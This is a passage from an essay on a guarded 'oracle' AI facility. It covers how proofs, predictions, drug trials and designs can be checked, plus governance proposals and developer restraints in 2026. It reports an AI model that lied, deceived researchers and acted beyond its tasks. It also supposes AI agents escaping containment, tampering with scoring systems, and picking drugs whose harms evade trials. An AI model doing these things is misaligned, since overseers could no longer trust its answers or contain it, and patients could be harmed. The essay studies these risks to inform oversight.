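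The guarantee covers the theorem as written in code, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. Suppose a programmer means to prove something about every whole number between 3 and 5 but writes "larger than 5 and smaller than 3". Any claim about such numbers passes, because no such numbers exist. In the Riemann case, the checkers confirmed that the statement exactly matched the definition already in Mathlib.

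An author can also cheat by assuming the result, since adding the Riemann hypothesis to the axioms reduces its proof to one line. Sutherland found that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The kernel might also contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in different languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A facility would need a similar precaution for any answer that is also a program, because a program can harm the computer that checks it.

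A checker cannot show that a result is new. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. (A cancer patient would not mind if the cure turned out to be in an old paper. The difference matters to anyone who cites such results as evidence that an oracle could discover what researchers have not.)

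A correct theorem need not be useful or harmless either. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though proving it confirms many other results that mathematicians had derived from it. Air and blood follow the Navier–Stokes equations only approximately, so a theorem about the equations may not hold exactly for them. And if an oracle produced a fast method for finding the prime factors of very large numbers, with a valid proof that it worked, the kernel would accept the proof, and anyone with a suitable computer could use the method to break much of the encryption that protects banks and hospitals.

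### Anthropic's enzymes and the Copenhagen group

An AI's answer in biology usually needs laboratory testing as well as computation. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) presented the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. They concern reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA.

About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching public DNA databases, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). They examined more than 200,000 enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 that seemed worth a closer look. One agent noticed a long row of short, evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system from which scientists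 developed a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Human scientists ran the experiments and found that the row of repeats produces a series of distinct short RNAs, as the comparison with CRISPR suggested it might. But nobody knows what ART does, and outside scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Amodei as telling the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new way of editing genes. He also acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system.

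Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he briefly consulted for included them in a 2023 patent filing. His group had not yet published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft papers. During that work, Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

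Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The company saw Claude's main contribution as spotting the RNA molecules and the accompanying protein. Mestre said his group had spotted them more than a year earlier. He was also struck that Claude had retrieved data from the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed.

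There is good evidence that Mestre's group was first. The New York Times, which originally published the article, examined messages and figures documenting Mestre's work, and a bioengineer in San Francisco said he had been discussing the systems with the group for years. The evidence that Claude learned of the systems from Mestre is much weaker. Mestre himself says that he cannot be sure and that "coincidences happen".

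A sealed facility could settle part of such a dispute. If its operators recorded every document they brought in, an investigator could check the record for Mestre's drafts, although tracing what the AI had learned in its original training would be harder. Searching the databases would also suit a contained AI quite well. Staff could copy them into the facility, let the AI search them, and allow only a list of 20 candidates out. Chemists could then test the candidates one at a time.

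### Containment can fail

None of these cases tested whether an AI would stay inside a sealed facility. In 2026, however, AI agents left their test environments and reached outside systems.

These incidents make it unreasonable to treat containment as certain. They cannot be used to estimate the facility's failure rate, because the facility would presumably have stronger barriers, and an AI that can return only a number would have fewer opportunities to get past them than an agent would. But even a 1 per cent chance of failure each year would add up to about 18 per cent over 20 years.

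A containment failure could also weaken the checks on the AI's answers. An AI that gets out may learn any secret tests or tamper with the automatic system that scores a counterfactual oracle. The check on the Riemann proof did not depend on Anthropic's ability to contain Claude, because strangers ran it on many separate computers. Operators who are unsure of their barriers should therefore prefer answers that outsiders can test.

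### Which answers people can check

Answers differ a great deal in how much of what matters a check can cover.

| Answer | How people check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Software tests every step, often within hours | Whether the theorem is the one people meant, and what they will do with it |
| A measurable prediction | A laboratory makes the measurement, often within weeks | Any property that the laboratory did not measure |
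| A drug tested in patients | Doctors compare groups of patients for months or years | Rare harms, late harms, and harms to people outside the trials |
| A complex design | Engineers test parts of it and perhaps a small version | Combined effects, effects of scale, and properties nobody thought to test |

A prediction ranks just below a proof because it makes a limited claim about the world. Chemists can measure how tightly a molecule binds, and Anthropic's biologists could test whether the repeats produced short RNAs. It is a mistake to treat a successful prediction as evidence for something else, such as the molecule's safety or a future use in gene therapy.

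The ranking counts against the hopeful case. A cure for pancreatic cancer would be a drug, and an invention that transforms the economy would probably be a complex design, but the most thoroughly checked answer of 2026 was a theorem with no immediate use. Proofs and predictions can still help develop a drug, and the facility could ask for those first, but trials would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

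### What 3,000 healthy patients can hide

Suppose the facility's drug has a rare side effect that people hardly ever suffer otherwise, and none of the 3,000 trial patients who take it is affected. If the true risk for each patient is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is

(1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a trial of 3,000 will have no cases. Such a trial could therefore miss the harm, but would probably find a much more common one. By the "rule of three" in statistics, when none of n patients shows a harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n.

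Three divided by 3,000 is 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people later take the drug, a trial with no cases is compatible with 10,000 of them suffering the harm. The true number may well be zero, but the trial cannot show that. Lowering the limit to 100 cases would require 300,000 patients to take the drug without one case.

Doctors can keep looking for side effects after a drug's approval. If a side effect occurred in 1 in 1,000 users, about 30 of the first 30,000 would have it. If it were unusual enough for doctors to notice and report, regulators could act long before the drug reached 10 million people.

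A common illness is harder to trace to the drug. If 1 in 100 patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, doctors would expect 30 among the 3,000. A drug that causes heart attacks in another 1 in 1,000 would raise the expected number to 33, but chance alone often changes a count of that size by five or six. A trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Among 10 million users, the drug would again cause 10,000 heart attacks, but they would be mixed with 100,000 that it did not cause.

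Adding patients to a trial does not help if the harm appears after the trial has ended. Suppose a drug harms 1 in 1,000 users, but only after five years. It goes on sale three years after the trial began, and 2 million people start taking it each year. By the time the trial patients reach five years, 4 million others have started the drug. Doctors still following the 3,000 trial patients would expect only about three cases, and might not connect them with a drug the patients had started five years before. If stopping the drug did not undo the damage, about 4,000 of its users would later suffer the harm even if sales ended that day.

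### Harms that avoid the trial

The rule of three assumes that trial patients are like the people who will later take the drug, and that nothing has been arranged to spare them its harm. A misaligned AI could break these assumptions by favouring a molecule whose harm appears too late for the trial to record, or only in people trials usually exclude.

Suppose 2 per cent of the 10 million users belong to a group that the trial excluded, and the drug harms one in ten of them. That makes 20,000 cases, twice as many as the rule allowed. Yet the trial would show none of them, even if it were ten times as large with the same exclusions. The 95 per cent limit would still be correct for patients like those in the trial.

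The operators could make such a flaw harder to hide by including unusual patients, following some of them for much longer, and releasing the drug to a few thousand people before everyone else. These measures would also help against honest mistakes. But the operators still couldn't reliably estimate the remaining risk, because nobody knows how well the AI understands the tests or how many harmful molecules would pass them.

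### Designs with properties nobody tested

An answer's length does not determine how hard it is to check. The files of the Riemann proof total about 239 million bytes, roughly ten times the size of the battery file in the forum story. Yet readers could confirm in a day that the proof was correct, because they knew exactly what it had to establish. Nobody could write an equally exact requirement for the battery factory, because it would have to cover everything a factory must not do.

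Engineers would have to test the factory's parts and then some of their interactions. Even 100 parts can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations would be irrelevant, and experienced engineers would know which to try first. But their experience comes from factories that people designed, and the oracle's design would be valuable mainly where it differed from those.

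Building a small version first would catch many mistakes and limit the damage from others, but it would miss effects that appear only at scale. No test of a single refrigerator, for example, would have revealed the damage that refrigerants did to the ozone layer.

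## Proposals for a guarded facility and the pressure to relax it

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, a group of harmful refrigerants, and industry switched to substitutes. Some people want a similar agreement for the most powerful AI, with one guarded facility doing the dangerous work while everyone else stops. Others want no central facility and would let many organisations build AI, provided it stayed a tool. Either arrangement might have to last for decades, and competitors, customers and even the operators would have reasons to loosen it.

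### The Island, MAGIC and tool AI

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who later chaired a British government taskforce on AI, proposed "the Island" in a Financial Times essay in April 2023. Today in the Markets reprints the essay as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Experts trying to build superintelligent AI would work in a facility with no outside connection and the best possible security, and all other attempts would be illegal. Hogarth calls this a thought experiment and gives it only a few sentences. He cites CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as evidence that governments can run risky research together without a profit motive.

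The cancer facility would release answers and keep the AI, whereas the Island would release the AI once it was "provably safe". Hogarth does not mention releasing any answers before then, so if nobody proved the AI safe, the Island might never cure anyone. He knows the harm of having no cure, because his sister, a doctor, died in 2015 of a brain tumour that had no known cure.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), published that October, sets out a fuller plan. A treaty would give one consortium a monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and would have to verify that each result was safe before releasing it. If its systems proved safe enough, it could move on to general-purpose AI that automates much of the economy. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the discoveries to attract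 members, since sharing information with one more country costs almost nothing. That is true of a drug's formula, but somebody would still have to pay for the trials, and each country would need factories or the money to buy the drug.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues against building superintelligence at all for now. It proposes that governments ban AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties would remain legal under rules that tighten with the risk, so what Aguirre calls "smart and general passive 'oracles'" would still be allowed. Caps on computing power would reinforce the ban, and developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm, even without proof that they were careless.

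| Plan | Who would run it | What may leave | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | An intergovernmental body like CERN | AI systems, once provably safe | Hogarth does not say | Buyers and sellers of the AI, with no rule for sharing |
| MAGIC | A consortium of countries under a treaty | Verified discoveries, and later safe general-purpose AI | World leaders and AI experts | Member countries |
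| Tool AI | Companies, public bodies and nonprofits | Any system that regulators license | Regulators, after independent audits | Customers, and the public through taxes or shareholdings |

MAGIC's entry under "who decides" comes from a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), which says innovation could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts determined it was safe and beneficial. A real facility would need a more precise rule, because leaders and experts will sometimes disagree about whether to release a drug.

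Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not discuss whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible, and that a single laboratory could slow research by limiting the variety of approaches. Even its safety research could be dangerous. If the consortium found a way to get the same abilities from smaller models, others could apply the method to larger ones, so its findings would need vetting before it shared them, even with members. They argue that secrecy is possible because the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret while 130,000 people worked on it, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the project.

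Aguirre admits that his plan would mean waiting longer for "the cure to all diseases", and calls this "a real cost". He thinks people may lose surprisingly little by keeping to tools, though RAND modelled a loss of about 40 per cent of output by 2045 at its median growth rates. He also argues that if some benefits do require more dangerous AI, waiting until it is safe would still let almost everyone enjoy them. That is a little generous, because about 60 million people die each year. After a ten-year wait, the benefits would come too late for some 600 million people, or about one in 14 of those now alive, though AI could not have saved all of them and better tools would save some. Such a delay is still far better than a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the case for waiting depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is.

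### Why people might let the AI act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will not keep to tools for long, because agents are more useful and better at learning. Users want the job done, and a tool only advises them on how to do it. As machines improve, the person who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process. The essay's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

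The same could happen to the cancer facility's committee. If each round of laboratory work takes six weeks and the committee's review takes one, abolishing the committee would speed up the work by 17 per cent. If a robotic laboratory finishes each round in three days, abolishing the committee would more than triple the speed. Colleagues would then have a much stronger reason to complain about the committee, even though its work had not changed. The pressure would be weaker in a five-year drug trial, where a week's review hardly matters.

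On learning, Gwern argues that an agent can choose what to study next. For example, a trial whose organisers check results as they arrive can often stop much earlier than one with a fixed number of patients. The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions.

The proof compares abilities and leaves out danger. An agent that could limit itself to answering may not choose to, which is why people want containment. The gap in learning may also be smaller than the essay suggests, since language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text that people have already written. An oracle could also propose the next experiment for the staff to carry out. According to the essay, laws and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but "the pressure will always be there".

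Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have already given in to the pressure. If Anyone Builds It answers the question of whether developers can just keep the AI in a box with "They won't." Companies let their models run code and read people's emails and calendars because this makes the models more profitable. A company that refused would lose out to a more reckless one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that developers are trying to make their AIs into agents because users want them. This describes commercial products well, but a publicly funded facility with nothing to sell would have less reason to relax its controls, unless its government feared that a rival's agents were pulling ahead.

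### Rules that bind every developer

The argument about reckless competitors depends on the law allowing them to be reckless. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti argues that governments could enforce limits on everyone because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and satellites can photograph them.

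Miotti co-wrote MAGIC with two others in 2023. By June 2026 he was calling for an international ban on developing superintelligence, and his article makes no exception for a guarded facility. He says no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", developing it. He also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence projects impossible to monitor within a few years.

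Rules could apply only to the most capable systems, leaving hospitals free to use software that reads scans. MAGIC would base the threshold on the computing used in training, and suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations. Hogarth's essay gives the same figure for the largest model of 2022, and developers have since gone far beyond it. As algorithms improve, developers can also do more below any fixed threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower it over time, but this would bring more developers under the ban.

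A threshold based on computing can also miss small, specialised systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A model similar in size to AlphaFold that specialised in viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger one that wrote advertisements. He suggests putting such a virus model in a stricter tier even if it only answered questions.

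Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July another campaign group, the AI Futures Project led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people can slow its development but cannot prevent it. In the United States alone, such a policy would have to survive at least three presidential elections.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers held back some of their models in 2026, and governments intervened too. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. It later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. The restrictions did not last, and by November the public could use Fable 5.2 and organisations could apply for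 Mythos 5.2 through the vetting programme.

This is good evidence that a government can make a leading developer switch off a product. But the administration was controlling who could use the models, not requiring anyone to contain them.

OpenAI's restrictions came closer to containment. After its agents reached outside systems in July, the company paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs remained on hold afterward, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said meeting stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, one of its research models gained limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training and tool use for its most capable models.

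That pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October after finding and repairing further weaknesses, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so containment was tighter than before the pause. But the company did not announce the restart until 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had reviewed its internal systems, had not verified its repairs to the weaknesses they found.

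OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gangwar (2026) relays in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

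The next version was on sale by November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI also rates it "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry. The company expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. InfoCity says it beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on a test called Agents' Last Exam, at a twentieth of the cost. Gwern's essay would lead one to expect this competition over how cheaply an AI can act.

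The year's events therefore partly contradict the prediction that developers will never accept limits. Developers accepted expensive limits, but only for days or weeks and mostly after something had gone wrong, and they usually decided for themselves when to lift them. A guarded facility would have to keep its limits for years while everything seemed to be going well.

Withholding a model from the public does not contain it. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, yet its reported misconduct happened inside OpenAI, where staff were testing what it could do. A contained model could also be available to the public. For example, an oracle that returned only a number could serve millions of people from a sealed building.

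Withholding a model from public release can make some problems harder to find. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities. A facility with 50 vetted users would have to find those abilities through deliberate testing.

### Cancer instead of self-improvement

In November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed in Townhall that AI developers work on curing disease instead of racing to build systems that design their own successors. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Several company heads had then endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress, and developers had agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Thayer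 approves of these steps but says they leave open what the companies should do instead.

He wants each developer to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public, and the evaluators would check that it does. He cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40 per cent for putting their models to work, which leaves more than 60 per cent for research and training. His pledge would cut that share to 25 per cent or less. But if a company's total computing power grew to 2.4 times its current level, a quarter of the new total would equal 60 per cent of the old one, and self-improvement could continue at the same pace. The pledge also would not require containment, since a developer could serve businesses by selling them agents.

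Thayer also wants President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission towards curing cancer before his term ends. The mission is a US Department of Energy programme, launched by executive order in November 2025, that combines federal supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The order calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, so the mission is closer to an AI running its own laboratory than to an oracle.

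Trump's term ends in January 2029, 26 months after the article appeared. Based on Novartis's averages, a drug that entered human trials on the day of publication would need about eight years. Thayer calls the goal "very doable" and suggests that computing power may now limit medical discovery more than ideas do. Developers have committed $2.4 billion to the mission, about the cost of two to five late-stage osteoporosis trials, but the commitment is in computing power, which can't pay for the nurses and patients those trials need.

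To show that Americans distrust the industry, Thayer cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. In another, 63 per cent believed the technology could destroy humanity. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the wording of the questions, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly people hold such views. It is also hard to tell from them what people would think of a guarded facility. Someone who wants an immediate halt might object to MAGIC, which would eventually try to build general-purpose AI, but not to an oracle that only picks molecules.

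### Who chooses the questions

Even if containment works perfectly and every answer is honest, the people who control the questions gain unusual power. An operator could ask which of ten drugs will fail its final trial. The answer is a single number, but the operator could use it to make a fortune by betting against the company's shares. A defence ministry could ask which of 200 sites most probably hides a rival's missiles. Either question could be put to the oracle without anyone outside knowing.

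The operators would also gain power over science. If the laboratory could test only 100 answers a year, whoever chose the questions would decide whether pancreatic cancer came before malaria. Other researchers might abandon a problem because they or their investors expected the facility to solve it first. If the operators then decided not to ask about that problem, there might be nobody working on it.

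Aguirre warns that major powers will not stand by if they think a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage. A country that ran the facility alone could provoke sabotage or even war, however carefully it contained the AI, because its rivals could not tell whether it was asking only about cancer.

MAGIC's remedy is joint ownership, which would let countries that would otherwise lose the race influence the consortium's work and share in the results. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require "narrow participation in the most advanced research", in which case most members would have to trust the few whose scientists had access. The host country could also seize the site. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a host like Singapore, which has strong relationships with both the United States and China, but a small country might find it hard to resist pressure from either.

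Each member could have a veto over questions. If ten countries each independently rejected one in ten legitimate questions, only about 35 per cent would get through. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but it would let six countries ask something that the other four regarded as a threat.

The operators could keep a complete record of questions and answers for outside inspectors. This would discourage abuse if staff could not use the AI without leaving a record. The inspectors would have to keep dangerous answers secret, so the public would still rely on a small group. The inspectors would also need the power to stop the work, since the outside reviewers at OpenAI could report weaknesses but had not confirmed the repairs.

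Sharing the facility's benefits is easier than sharing control of it, but can also fail. Hausenloy and colleagues credit the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property with helping poorer countries obtain medicines. But it also required most of those countries to grant drug patents, and its members did not clearly affirm their right to override those patents to protect public health until 2001. A treaty for the facility would have to settle from the start who could manufacture the facility's cures and at what price.

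Aguirre proposes public or nonprofit developers, payments to the people whose data trained the AI, and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends. He acknowledges that only some governments could tax the companies to finance such a fund. He also considers letting anyone download the models, which would let far more people ask them questions. But users could then remove the safety measures, and the models could no longer be contained in a facility. A public fund would avoid that danger, but people who received its dividends might still have no say in what the operators asked the AI.
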